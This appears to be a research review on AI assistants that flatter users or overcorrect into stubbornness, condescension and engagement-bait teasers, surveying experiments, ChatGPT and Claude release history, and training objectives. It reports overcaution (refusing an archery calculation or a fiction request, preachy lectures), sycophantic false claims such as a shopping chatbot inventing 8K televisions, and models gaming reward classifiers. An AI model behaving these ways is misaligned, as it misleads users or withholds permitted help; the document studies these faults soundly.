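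Lee also looked for a shared signal inside the models. With short replies, a classifier trained to spot which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon. With long replies, the classifier added no predictive power beyond the model's initial confidence. Lee interprets this to mean that a single tendency to change the answer governs both behaviours when reasoning is cut short, but not when the model can finish reasoning.

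This could explain part of the strong link that Shapira and colleagues found, though the commercial models they tested are far more capable than Lee's, which had at most 8 billion parameters. Lee's work also suggests caution about internal directions. Lee at first found a similarity of 0.785 between two of them, but withdrew the result because randomly shuffled labels gave similarities of 0.6 to 0.9.

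Letting models reason at greater length does not fully solve the problem. Qwen3-4B abandoned more right answers on academic subjects when it could write more, and step-by-step prompting often made the older models in the SMART experiments more sycophantic. When Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it abandoning right answers, the rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning in that experiment, so it is unclear whether the same adjustment would do less damage with a longer reply.

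### Stubbornness is not hostility

All of these experiments score only the model's verdict, not how it treats the user. "I've checked again and still get B" would earn the same mark as "It's B, and you'd know that if you had listened." Overcorrection here therefore means stubbornness and needless contradiction, mostly on questions of fact, though some tests used moral dilemmas or matters of taste. Finding it would be no evidence that the model had become antagonistic.

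The experiments also can't detect attempts to prolong a conversation. The researchers wrote the user's messages in advance and fixed the number of turns, so no user could argue back or leave. The training rewarded models for keeping correct answers or accepting good evidence, not for prolonging the conversation.

Needless contradiction might provoke real users into replying more. If the assistant dismissed the lease showing a rent of $90, the coffee cart's owner could send it again, explain it or give up. Any extra messages would be a sign that the assistant had failed, like the extra searches users made during the Bing bug.

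## How did users and companies react when assistants became more argumentative?

Since August 2025, customers have argued back, complained in public and cancelled, which the scripted users in those tests could not do. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, have repeatedly adjusted their models' manner over the same period. These adjustments show what each company regarded as a fault.

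### ChatGPT goes from too cold to too preachy

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, a little over three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, and said the new model was less sycophantic. Many users complained on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression and missed its "warmth and understanding".

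Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back. By August 15 the company was also making GPT-5 warmer, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, whose writer had preferred the colder version. Altman expected most users to like the warmer version better, but wrote that the real solution was to let people customize ChatGPT's style.

This backlash is weak evidence about how users react to disagreement, because none of the complaints that Platformer describes were about a model contradicting its user. People missed GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI had also moved everyone to GPT-5 without warning, which disrupted some people's work and took away their choice of model.

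The complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant in early 2026 are more relevant. Some Reddit users who only wanted information felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT told them to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling". Some cancelled their subscriptions over the tone, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*.

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company conceded that the older model could be "preachy", "overbearing" and "cringe", and printed replies from both models side by side. In one example, a user wanted help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length what it would not calculate, in case the figures made a weapon more effective. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked about the bow, the arrow and the wind.

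Another user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", although the user hadn't suggested they were broken. The reply is meant to comfort and doesn't dispute anything the user said, but it treats them as fragile. This condescension is a form of antagonism that a test for insults alone would miss.

GPT-5.3 Instant's reply dropped that opening but told the user that dating there is "harder for high-quality people". The older reply had included similar compliments, so in this example OpenAI removed the condescension but not the flattery. OpenAI chose the examples itself, so they aren't evidence of how common either habit was.

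On questions in fields such as medicine and law, OpenAI found that the new model also produced 26.8% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) than earlier models when it could search the web, and 19.7% fewer when it couldn't. The model therefore became less stern without becoming less accurate, although these tests didn't measure how well it corrected mistaken users.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record five changes to the style of ChatGPT's Instant models in just over four months:

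| Date in 2026 | Model | Stated change |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and "overly declarative" phrases |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of replies |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in conversation, with fewer overlong replies |

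After the March 3 change, TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed* compared GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant on the same prompts and still found plenty to call "cringe" in the new model.

In *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user described a subtler problem, in which the model sounded friendly but kept correcting claims the user hadn't made. Suppose the coffee cart's owner writes that she would break even at 44 cups a day as long as the rent stays at $110. The assistant replies that she is "only half right", because the rent could rise. The reply is polite and true, but it corrects a mistake she didn't make. The laboratory tests of overcorrection would miss this because they scored only verdicts.

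The user was happy for the model to raise a concern, as long as it presented the concern as something to check and acknowledged that it might have misunderstood the user. They did not want flattery or blind agreement.

The post received one like. Part of its text also appears word for word in another forum thread, *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, so someone counting complaints could count the same person twice.

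By the time GPT-5.5 Instant became the default, users' complaints about ChatGPT included its emojis. PC World's *ChatGPT’s new default model is dialing back the annoying emojis* describes a writer who had taken a break from ChatGPT partly because of them. In August OpenAI revised its published guidelines again, this time to clarify how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises.

### Teasers that neither flatter nor insult

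In March 2026, ChatGPT users noticed replies that ended with bait for another message. People in *Ask HN*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, discussed "fear-driven" suggestions. One compared an offer of "two small tweaks" to advertisements promising "one weird trick". Several blamed OpenAI's advertising plans, and one was sure that engagement was one of the company's key targets.

A sample reply in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant ends similarly. It explains a baseball signing, then offers to say why the off-season felt quieter than expected, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". Thirteen days later, OpenAI released an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" and gave "You'll never believe…" as an example.

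A teaser like this works like a hint that there is one more thing to say, which kept people longest in the experiments on goodbyes. It doesn't praise the user, dispute a claim or show hostility.

Some people suspected that training had rewarded the teasers. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by a researcher, gives evidence against this. The researcher asked several GPT-5 models, without a system prompt, "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often drew teasers in ChatGPT. None of the 450 answers contained one. After correcting three mistakes by the AI grader, the researcher also found no teasers in 864 answers that eight models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to other questions.

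On the ChatGPT website, the same question still produced teasers on March 16 but not on March 17. The teasers also seemed to appear in several models at once and then disappear from all of them. This suggests a change in ChatGPT's instructions, although the researcher says earlier training might have made the models prone to respond to those instructions with teasers. Even if the instructions were the cause, OpenAI could have written them to increase engagement or produced the teasers by accident. OpenAI didn't say which in its release note.

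The researcher counted teasers as bait, but not ordinary offers to do related work, which appeared in 70.6% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers and 16.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. An offer such as "I can compare the rent at three other pitches" tells the coffee cart's owner what she would get, while a teaser such as "There's one thing about your pitch you'll never believe" makes her send a message to find out.

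OpenAI says it tracks return visits and doesn't judge success by time spent. A teaser that prompts one more message but irritates people enough to keep them away therefore fails by OpenAI's own standard. The release note gives no figures on how the teasers affected return visits or time spent.

### Anthropic looks for the right amount of pushback

Anthropic has been more explicit about the trade-off. In December 2025, it published an account of how it protects users' wellbeing, including a test of whether its models could change direction partway through a conversation. Anthropic gave the models real conversations with older Claude models and had them continue as if they had written the earlier replies. Haiku 4.5, its small model, changed course appropriately in 37% of cases, compared with 16.5% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for the larger Opus 4.5.

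Anthropic hadn't selected conversations in which the older model had clearly gone wrong, so the results don't mean that Opus 4.5 flattered users in the other 90%. In a separate test of long simulated conversations, all three models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1.

Anthropic attributed Haiku's higher score to training that emphasized pushback, which it had found could "feel excessive to the user". It had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thought that probably explained the model's lower score. The company was therefore willing to do worse on one test of sycophancy to make a model less confrontational.

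Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) then measured sycophancy in ordinary use. The researchers took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a common topic, and on these figures they account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. One frequent pattern was Claude agreeing that the other person was wrong after hearing only the user's side.

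Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users objected to something it had told them, compared with 9% where they didn't. Users objected more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in other areas (15% on average). Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when someone objects. The grading method may account for some of the difference, because one criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and it could only fail that if a user challenged it.

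Anthropic used these findings to train Opus 4.7. It created artificial conversations about relationships that reproduced the ways people object, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. The model wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The grades in this part of the training therefore didn't depend on whether a user liked the reply or continued the conversation.

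Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Its rate of sycophancy on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, and its rate across all personal guidance was also lower. Anthropic doesn't claim the new training caused the improvement, because many things change between models.

In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 gave a more useful answer than a simple yes or no, explaining that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

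A model that overcorrected and quibbled over everything might still do well on the published criteria. They cover whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly, but not whether its pushback was justified.

### Complaints about Claude

Users had already spent weeks complaining that Opus 4.6 had become worse when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Within two days, a Reddit post calling the new model a "serious regression" had 3,100 upvotes. Favilli's *Opus 4.7* lists several possible reasons for the backlash that are unrelated to how the model spoke to users. For example, it retrieved information from long documents less reliably and could use up to 35% more tokens for the same input.

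Users also disagreed about the model's manner. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a roundup of reactions on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that many people found the model hostile, but raises the concern that it was too agreeable. Favilli's main complaint was sycophancy. Yen, in *Claude Opus 4.7 became me, and I don't like me*, disliked how often the model restated and elaborated the user's arguments before agreeing with them.

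These reports could all be accurate, because people bring different topics, custom instructions and habits of argument to a model, and its replies vary. But the reports make it unsafe to infer from a few angry posts that Anthropic had overcorrected.

Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as more likely to flag uncertainty about its own work, and some users disliked the change, according to Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade*. Admitting uncertainty is different from disagreeing with the user, though both can annoy someone who wants a quick answer.

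The most detailed complaint about argumentative assistants came in June 2026 from Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent. In *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?*, he wrote that the problem began with Claude Opus 4.7, eased in 4.8 and became "insufferable" in Fable, a more powerful model. He said Fable added caveats about things he hadn't claimed, raised irrelevant points about wording and seemed desperate for the last word. He even objected to the phrase "I'd like to gently push back", which he considered passive-aggressive.

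Cohen offered several explanations. Safety training might have taught Claude to suspect users of trying to trick it. Anthropic might have made a clumsy attempt to reduce sycophancy, or trained Claude on too many quarrelsome Reddit threads. He was most confident that a focus on coding had made Claude worse at conversation. He had no access to the training, so these are guesses, and only one of them involves overcorrecting for sycophancy.

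He did try a small experiment. He asked Fable and Opus 4.6 the same question, then gave Opus 4.6 a description of Fable's reply, which Opus 4.6 called obnoxious. This is weak evidence because Opus 4.6 had just answered the question itself and may have favoured its own answer. A fairer test would have people rate both replies without knowing which model wrote them.

Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, also found Claude preachy, but ranked the models differently from Cohen, who considered Sonnet 4.6 the best model to talk to about anything human. Grush had the most problems with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and the fewest with Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

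In Grush's main example, Sonnet 5 refused to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims, even after he repeatedly explained that it was fiction. When he repeated the prompts in a new conversation, the model wrote the scenario without objecting. A single bad conversation is therefore weak evidence of how even that model usually behaves.

In a poll of 168 voters accompanying Grush's article, 36% said Claude had become far too preachy and pushed back too hard, 14% had met the problem only once or twice, and 39% had no problems. The voters were not a random sample of Claude's users, because they had read an article about the fault and chosen to vote on it, but even among them slightly more had no problems than found Claude far too preachy.

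Anthropic's own tests provide stronger evidence that a model can become more discouraging as it becomes less flattering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, published on June 30, reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing towards the user. These results don't prove that one change caused the other, but Anthropic does at least measure harshness separately from sycophancy.

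Later complaints were about other faults. In August, Mun logadan (2026) in effect complained of too little pushback in *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?* Mun logadan preferred earlier models because they stopped to ask when an instruction was unclear, while Opus 5 acted on its own assumptions. In September, The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected Hacker News comments about Fable 5.1 that focused on quality, usage limits and price.

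By November, Anthropic was saying that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, treats the choice between its style and the cheaper Opus 5.5's as a matter of taste. This doesn't show that Anthropic had solved the arguing, because people tend to complain publicly about whatever changed most recently.

### Do annoyed users leave or type more?

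The reports of people cancelling ChatGPT over GPT-5.2's tone suggest that a company loses some users when its chatbot is condescending by default. Entrepreneur doesn't say how many people cancelled, and some may have come back or had other reasons. News coverage is also most likely to feature people who were angry enough to announce that they were leaving.

Disagreement may have won customers. Favilli believes that many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude specifically because Opus would challenge a bad idea before it became expensive. This is one user's impression, but it fits the difference between a critic who finds the $110 rent and one who tells the coffee cart's owner to take a breath.

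Annoyed users may still type more before they leave, and both Cohen and Grush describe doing extra work. Cohen told Fable to stop arguing about recent news and search the web, and it then raised new objections. Grush explained his story repeatedly, then rebuilt the conversation from the beginning. Both men would have looked highly engaged by message count, but each later published an article about how bad the product had become.

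An argumentative model doesn't always prolong a session. Some users found Opus 4.7 hostile, but *Opus 4.7 Part 2* reports that Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, had trouble keeping it on long, detailed modelling work because it kept suggesting that they wrap things up. The roundup's author thought training on human approval had probably reinforced this habit by accident, since people like finishing projects.

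Whether a company benefits from longer conversations depends on how it earns money. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether a question takes two messages or 20, and each reply costs the company money to compute. If the plan has a usage limit, an argument also uses up some of what the subscriber has paid for. A company funded by advertising has more reason to prolong the conversation, because each message is another chance to show an ad.

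## Which training objectives discourage both flattery and provocation?

OpenAI and Anthropic often changed their assistants' manner only after customers complained about it. A better training objective might prevent some of the faults that prompt such complaints. Researchers have proposed several objectives to reduce sycophancy, but most ignore how an assistant treats the user, so they could fail to reduce provocation or even allow more of it.

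### Limiting agreement with false beliefs

The most direct method is to penalize a model for endorsing something false. The penalty has to be large enough to stop sycophancy from growing, but not so large that it distorts other things the model has learned. Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems explain when training amplifies sycophancy, calculate the smallest penalty that stops the growth.

They require that the trained model endorse a user's false belief no more often than the starting model did. Many possible models would meet this requirement. Among them, the researchers choose the one whose reply probabilities are closest to those that ordinary preference training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one such model, and that a developer can get it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that endorses the false belief:

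λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

- **β** is the strength of the drift penalty, as before.
- **m₁** is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's endorsing replies.
- **m₀** is the same average over its other replies.

In the coffee cart example, with rewards from user ratings, m₁ is 54.6 and m₀ is 14.3, which makes the penalty 0.33. Flattery then stays at its original 30% instead of rising to 62%, and the candid reply rises to 69%. The penalty doesn't apply when the user's belief is true, so it adds no incentive to contradict users who are right. However, the method only prevents flattery from increasing, so a model that starts out endorsing 30% of false beliefs will still endorse 30% of them.

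When the reward counts messages instead, flattery falls without any correction because provoking replies earn much more. The formula gives a penalty of zero, and 56% of replies are still provoking.

A developer could use the same mathematics to limit antagonism by averaging over antagonistic replies instead of over endorsing ones. The table applies each limit to the invented figures from the earlier example. Each cell shows the percentages of flattering, candid and provoking replies, which started at 30, 60 and 10.

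| Limit during training | Reward from ratings | Reward from message counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 37 / 1 | 23 / 21 / 56 |
| Agreement only | 30 / 69 / 1 | 23 / 21 / 56 |
| Antagonism only | 62 / 37 / 1 | 47 / 43 / 10 |
| Both | 30 / 69 / 1 | 30 / 60 / 10 |

When the reward is the message count, limiting antagonism alone raises flattery from 23% to 47%, because flattering replies draw slightly more messages than candid ones. Limiting both only returns the model to where it began. The developer would have to reward something users need, such as a correct answer, instead of the message count to improve on that.

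Rewarding politeness could be worse than limiting antagonism, because raters may consider the flattering reply the most polite. Naveed and Fain's participants found the strongly sycophantic chatbot more respectful than the "objective" one, so a reward based on such ratings would push a model back towards flattery.

Applying the agreement limit requires judging whether the user's belief is false and whether the reply endorses it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model or training a small classifier to detect endorsement. Either could make mistakes, which the chatbot being trained will tend to exploit. It might learn to imply agreement by selecting favorable facts, such as praising the coffee cart's location without mentioning the rent. It could also keep giving compliments, since the penalty covers only endorsement.

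Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. With this penalty, sycophancy could grow on some prompts while falling on others. The researchers proved that their correction makes the smallest change, but have not trained a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several replies.

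### Giving the same answer whatever the user believes

A developer can avoid deciding which beliefs are false by comparing a model's answers to users who lean opposite ways. If nothing changes except the user's opinion, the answer shouldn't change either. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this idea into a score:

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards yes / share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards no)

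A model scores 0.30 if it answers yes 80% of the time to users who lean towards yes and 40% of the time to users who lean towards no. A score of zero means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict users. The score can therefore reveal overcorrection, which a count of false agreements would miss. It also works for moral and political questions with no agreed answer.

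The researchers tested six models on 500 questions from each of three collections, covering personal disputes, choices between two written answers, and public debates. The simulated users varied in how certain they sounded, and the models had to answer in one word. Most scores were positive, and they generally rose as the user sounded more certain. The highest average was 1.35, for Mistral Large 3 choosing between written answers, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22 to 1. That average is partly due to the formula, because the score jumps to about 6 if a model never gives an answer under one condition, and a few such cases can dominate the average.

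Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to contradict users on the debate questions. When users asked very confident leading questions, it scored −0.97, meaning it answered yes about nine times as often to users who leaned towards no as to those who leaned towards yes. The wording may explain some of this, because "yes" is an ambiguous answer to a negative question.

Bhalla and Gligorić then tried telling the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence them. This made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and Haiku more contrary. A longer prompt worked better. It gave ten worked examples and had the model go through five steps:

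1. Identify what the user is suggesting.
2. Consider the answer if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. State the answer it would give if it ignored the user's assumption.
5. Weigh both possibilities and decide.

With the most confident users, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score on the debate questions from 1.40 to 0.02. It worked less well with Gemma 3 4B, which still scored 0.37, and it made Haiku contradict users more, with a score of −0.37. The worked examples all came from debates, but they also reduced sycophancy for most models on the other two collections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence with the longer prompt. The researchers did not repeat that check with the other models.

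These results come from prompting, not training. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest using their score as a training signal, but warn that a model might learn to disagree or hedge every time. Rewarding scores close to zero would discourage constant disagreement, but a model could still earn the reward by hedging or ignoring users. The score also can't detect antagonism, because it is based on one-word answers, which leave hardly any room for it.

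Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore users' opinions. They asked a model a plain question and saved its reply. They added an opinion to the question, such as "I like answer A", and trained the model to still give the saved reply. In a variant, they trained the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match its activity on the plain question.

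The table compares these methods with two alternatives. One trained the model on saved replies from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other used direct preference optimization to favor the model's reply to the plain question over its reply when the question included an opinion. "Resists" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested, and "accuracy" is the percentage it got right without any suggestion.

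| Training | Gemma 3 27B resists | Gemma 3 27B accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Match its own replies | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Match its internal activity | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Copy GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Preference pairs | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |

Training the models to match their own replies reduced sycophancy a good deal in Gemma and a little in Gemini. Training on the preference pairs made Gemini considerably more sycophantic, even though the pairs favored the reply that the user's opinion had not influenced. A sensible objective can still fail, so developers need to test the trained model.

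This evidence has a gap because the user favored a wrong answer throughout both the training and the test, so a model could do well by learning to avoid whatever the user suggested. Making half of the suggestions correct would reveal whether it had. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. In a related experiment, they trained Gemini to resist tricks that disguise harmful requests, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 98% to 73%. They had not included examples to prevent this and expect that adding them would help.

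Consistency training can affect a model's tone as well as its conclusions, because the model learns to reproduce the whole reply. If it answers a plain question courteously, it learns to stay courteous when a user adds a mistaken opinion. A developer could also pair calm questions with angry versions to discourage the model from returning a user's hostility. But this training would preserve whatever tone the model already had, including condescension. The model should also change its tone in some cases, such as when a user mentions a bereavement, so people would still have to decide which details it should ignore.

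### Rewarding changes made for good reasons

An assistant that gave the same answer even after the coffee cart's owner proved that her rent was $90 would be consistent but useless. A better objective would reward a model for changing its answer after good evidence and penalize it for changing after mere pressure. One simple measure is the percentage of answers it changes after evidence minus the percentage it changes after pressure. A model that always or never changes its answer would score zero.

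This measure can reverse a ranking based on sycophancy alone. In the experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 was much harder to sway than Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted suggestions from a trustworthy source only 6 percentage points more often than suggestions from users, compared with 20 points for Sonnet 5. The gap is an incomplete measure of quality because a model that is usually right has less reason to change its answers.

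Ma and colleagues' joint training shows that a developer can reward both resistance and updating, although the trade-off between the two persisted in some tests. A model could game such a reward by accepting anything that looks like evidence. The training data should therefore include bad evidence, such as a lease for a pitch on another street, and sound arguments from users who cite nothing.

Rewarding selectivity should reduce false agreement and needless contradiction. It would not discourage mockery, because the reward depends only on whether the answer changes.

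### Rating advice after its consequences

People often judge advice before they know how it turned out. If the reward comes from those early ratings, a model can raise its score by making users too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the evaluator has seen an outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them.

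In the main experiments, a simulated customer asked a shopping chatbot about three products, then bought one or none. The customer rated the chatbot immediately in ordinary preference training, but in hindsight training first learned whether the purchase met their needs. The simulator generated this outcome independently of the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot couldn't improve it by exaggerating. Simulator errors don't change this, since they don't depend on what the chatbot wrote.

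Under ordinary training, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The ordinarily trained chatbot falsely said that two models had it, while the chatbot with hindsight training correctly said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people use one of the two chatbots in a simulated shop. They scored value as 0 if a person bought nothing and −1 if the person bought something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

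| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that surveyed customers only at the end of the chat would have missed the difference. The difference is good evidence that delayed ratings can reduce flattering falsehoods, at least in a narrow task where the facts are clear. The evidence for other kinds of sycophancy is weaker. On a separate benchmark, the sycophancy rate was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after ordinary training and 66.7% after hindsight training.

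Rating advice in hindsight can also make a model too cautious. In the human experiment, buyers found out whether they had chosen well, but people who bought nothing learned nothing new. A model trained on such ratings might learn to discourage purchases, as the booking chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues talked users out of their trips. An assistant that advised against every coffee cart would never be blamed for a $300 loss, and few users would find out which carts would have succeeded. Telling people what they had missed would reduce this bias if the simulator could predict it reliably, which would be much harder for a family quarrel than for a television purchase.

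Delayed ratings could discourage provocation if they covered the conversation as well as the outcome. A user might be grateful to a rude assistant whose criticism saved her money, and still wish it had treated her better. Users would need to rate separately whether the advice was good, whether the assistant was respectful and whether the time was well spent. Participants in the shopping experiment chose from a few set questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether hindsight training would shorten an argument.

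After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Counting return visits would be a poor substitute for asking users how satisfied they are, because some participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

### Putting the objective in writing

Written rules can prohibit flattery and provocation by name. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out guidelines for the company's models, compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". The assistant may push back politely when a request seems to be against the user's interests, "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". These guidelines would favor the polite critic of the coffee cart and give the assistant a reason to stop arguing if the owner decides to go ahead.

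OpenAI later added two sections that concern engagement, "No other objectives" in September 2025 and "Respect real-world ties" that October. Both are root-level rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. "Respect real-world ties" discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, so a chatbot that pleaded with a lonely user not to leave would presumably break it.

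The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the assistant from pursuing goals of its own or its maker's, such as "revenue or upsell". The October 2025 version doesn't list time spent among these goals, though the list isn't meant to be complete. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the section as a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording allows OpenAI to reward time that does benefit users, so the commitment depends on how the company distinguishes beneficial from non-beneficial time, which it can't do by counting minutes.

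Together, several passages in the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution rule out both flattery and provocation. The constitution tells Claude not to flatter people and not to optimize for engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. It also warns against lecturing people who haven't asked for it and condescending about what they can handle.

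Rules affect a model only if developers train it to follow them. Developers can have another language model grade replies against the rules and use the grades as a reward, as Anthropic did in its targeted training on relationship advice. They can also use deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the rules before it answers. OpenAI says this method helps but is not a complete solution.

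A rule can also fail in practice. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's guidelines already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI says such failures can occur because training lags behind a new rule, accidentally teaches the opposite, or can't cover every situation. It adds that a model may give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, to look for these failures.

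A model trained on another model's grades could learn whatever the grader scores as polite. For example, "I'd like to gently push back" might earn points for courtesy, although it irritated Bram Cohen. Human raters would need to check the grades, and some of those raters should be the people the replies were written to.

Even a perfectly trained model wouldn't guarantee a product that avoids flattery and provocation. OpenAI says its guidelines describe the model, not the whole product, and a company could still choose which version to release by counting the messages each one gets.

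### What platforms have learned from other signals

Social media companies have more experience with alternatives to engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* summarizes evidence from a workshop of industry and university experts. It concludes that ranking by engagement keeps users, but companies can keep more of them by adding estimates of quality and surveys about individual posts. Similarly, Chai's smallest gain in retention came from rewarding continuation alone. A chatbot company might therefore lose little by giving message counts less weight, though the evidence from feeds may not carry over to assistants.

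Training on user surveys would probably reduce provocation more than it would reduce flattery. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, attacks on the reader's own side disappeared but attacks on the other side remained. If a chatbot asked users whether they wanted more replies like the last one, they might reject insults aimed at them but still approve of compliments or a reply calling their landlord a crook.

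Some platforms look for posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An assistant's developer could do something similar by showing a reply about a rent dispute to both tenants and landlords, and rewarding it only if both groups found it fair. This would discourage the assistant from automatically taking the user's side. However, it would require outside raters, because a private conversation has only one reader. The assistant could also earn the reward by writing something too vague for anyone to dislike.

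### A test for both failures

Each of these objectives misses something, so a developer needs separate tests for accuracy, manner and unnecessary use. A good design would start with pairs of conversations, where the user makes a correct claim in one and a similar but wrong claim in the other. Each conversation would have a calm version and an irritable one. The coffee cart's owner might say, correctly, that she breaks even at 44 cups a day, or claim that 40 is enough. The assistant should agree with the first claim and correct the second, whatever her mood.

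One group of raters would check the facts. Another would judge only how the assistant treated the user, including any condescension or insults, without knowing which claims were right. With the jobs separated, raters would be less likely to mark an unwelcome correction as rude or excuse an insult because it was accurate.

Researchers would measure unnecessary use by giving people tasks with a clear end and counting the messages they needed to finish. Finding the break-even point should take one message. It would take two if the assistant ended its reply with a teaser, and might take three or four if the assistant refused to believe the lease. The count should cover only completed tasks, and people who gave up should be counted separately, because otherwise an assistant that drove people away would look efficient.

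Finally, researchers would ask participants a day later and again a month later whether they were glad they had the conversation and whether they regretted acting on it. This would help distinguish a long argument that someone enjoyed from one they wished they had left. The table shows how four imaginary assistants might do.

| Assistant | Accepts correct claims | Corrects wrong claims | Respectful | No extra messages |
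|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Politely contradicts everyone | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Knows the facts but mocks users | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gives good advice but adds teasers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A company that averaged the four results could still release the mocking assistant, since it passes three of the four tests. Requiring a minimum score on each test would prevent a high accuracy score from making up for contempt.

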